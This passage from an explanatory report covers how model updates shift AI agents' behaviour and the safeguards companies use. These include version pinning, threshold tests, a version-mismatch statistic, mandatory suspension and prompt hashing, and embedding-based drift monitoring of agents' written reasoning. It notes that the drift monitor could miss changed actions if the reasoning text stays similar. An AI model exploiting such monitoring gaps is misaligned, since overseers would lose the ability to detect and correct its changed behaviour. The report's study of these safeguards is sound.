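The simplest safeguard is pinning, which means requesting a fixed version of a model by name. Pinning protects a company from new weights for as long as the developer offers the old version. Other parts of the agent can still change, and pinning would not necessarily have helped with Anthropic's bugs, which arose in the system that served the models. According to Chishti and colleagues, developers publish release notes but rarely disclose enough detail for a customer to work out why a model's behavior has changed.

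Chishti and colleagues propose that companies test each update before adopting it:

1. The company writes down what its application needs, with a threshold for each requirement.
2. It sorts test prompts into categories by risk and runs each prompt several times.
3. It compares the results in each category with that category's threshold.
4. If any category fails, it holds back the update until someone has reviewed it.

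In one example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, follow the required data format every time and produce no security flaws. Separate thresholds prevent an improvement in one category from hiding a failure in another.

Strict thresholds cause false alarms when a model's answers vary. A model that follows the format in 99% of replies has only a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 100 replies. Its chance is 78% for 25 replies, so a company could make its test easier to pass by shortening it.

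Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Database and login functions stayed stable, while tasks with a fixed data format changed more. For instance, one model wrapped its output in extra data. They also saw a possible silent update, when database code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. This is weak evidence of an update, because results also varied between identical runs. If a prompt fails 10% of the time by chance, it will pass all five runs one day and fail at least one of five the next about 24% of the time.

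When a provider announces a new version of a model, a company can test it before switching and, if the test fails, keep using the old version, which is still available. After a silent update, the company is already using the new version when the test fails, so the test can only alert it to the problem. The company then needs a fallback, such as another model it has already tested.

Testing for cooperation would require whole games as well as single prompts. It would also require pairing the new version with the old one, since the two may meet when companies upgrade at different times. Two copies of the new version could do well together by following a convention that the old version doesn't follow.

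### Measuring the difference between versions

Abbas and colleagues suggest a statistic for comparing two successive versions of an agent:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

where *x* is a request from a fixed test set and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the kind of outcome that version *t* chooses, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. In a repeated game, *x* could be a history of play and the outcome could be the next move. Suppose a company shows both versions the same 100 histories:

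| | New version cooperates | New version defects |
|---|---|---|
| Old version cooperates | 50 | 10 |
| Old version defects | 8 | 32 |

The cooperation rate fell only from 60% to 58%, but the versions act differently in 18 histories, so *D* is 18%. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of measure, which they called mismatch. On the happy-number test, 77.2% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, while its accuracy rose by less than 18 percentage points.

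Abbas and colleagues point out that some changes may be improvements, so a high *D* is a reason to inspect the requests that the two versions handle differently. They add that *D* misses changes in the content of answers when both versions answer. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

Randomness could also produce the result in the table without any update. Suppose the old version makes its usual move in 90% of runs for every history. Two runs of that version will then differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, which is the same 18%. To rule this out, the company should run the old version twice and check whether the new version differs from the old one more often than the two old runs differ from each other.

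A low *D* can also be misleading. Tit-for-tat and a policy that never forgives a defection choose the same move unless the partner has defected at some point and then cooperated in the latest round. If only 2 of the 100 histories are like this, *D* is 2%. But one accidental defection by the partner would permanently end cooperation under the unforgiving policy, whereas under tit-for-tat it would only interrupt cooperation briefly if the partner is forgiving.

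### Suspending an agent until it passes again

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose stricter rules for agents in financial institutions. If the developer releases a new version of the model, the institution must suspend the agent at once, discard its old record of normal behavior and repeat the full set of tests. High-risk and medium-risk agents get no exemptions. The institution must also store a hash of the approved system prompt and check it every time the agent runs. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the prompt.

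Between updates, the institution monitors the agent's written reasoning. A program turns each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers, or vector, so that similar texts point in similar directions. The drift measure is

*D* = 1 − (**g** · **p**) / (‖**g**‖ ‖**p**‖),

where **g** is the average vector from the approval tests and **p** is the average from recent use. It is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. If *D* passes a threshold, a person reviews the agent. If it passes 1.5 times the threshold, or the first warning goes unresolved for too long, the institution suspends the agent.

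The threshold must account for the number of texts behind **g** and **p**, which for a high-risk agent might be 500 and 100. Narayanan and Nagaraj first consider splitting the 500 texts into halves of 250 and measuring how much the halves differ by chance. In their simulation, this threshold flagged about 90% of high-risk agents that had not changed, although the target was 5%. It was too low because an average of 100 texts varies more than an average of 250. Repeatedly drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the approved texts fixed the problem.

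All of these results come from artificial vectors for 17 imaginary agents, with no language model involved. The rules can also miss silent updates. The institution learns of new versions by querying the developer's system, which would not reveal a silent update, and it can check only the prompts it has access to. Only the drift measure remains, and it could miss a change in actions if the agent's written reasoning stayed similar.

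### Has an update ever broken cooperation between agents?

No study or incident report discussed here documents two deployed agents that cooperated until an update and then stopped. None looked for such a case, so it may have happened unrecorded. The closest evidence is the change in GPT-4's code format, which could break a program that depended on the old format.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), a preprint, reports that as agents' behavior drifted, conflicts between them rose from 0.08 to 0.47 per task and the share of tasks completed successfully fell from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions about how agents behave.

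The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorted the simulated systems by a stability index and compared those with low and high scores. The index includes how often agents agree and how often people have to intervene, so low-scoring systems would tend to have more conflicts and interventions by definition.

Rath's simulation also concerns agents whose behavior gradually changes over hundreds of interactions without any update. If an agent's weights, instructions and tools stay the same and only its accumulated history differs, its policy has not changed in the sense used here. Restarting the agent with an empty history could restore its earlier behavior, but a restart would not undo an update.

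Most of the proposed safeguards are available only to the company that runs the agent. A supplier negotiating with that company's purchasing agent can't choose the agent's version, test it before an upgrade or inspect its system prompt. Unless the company announces a change, the supplier has to infer it from the agent's offers. By the time it does, it may already have accepted worse terms or retaliated against a fault that it mistook for a deliberate move.
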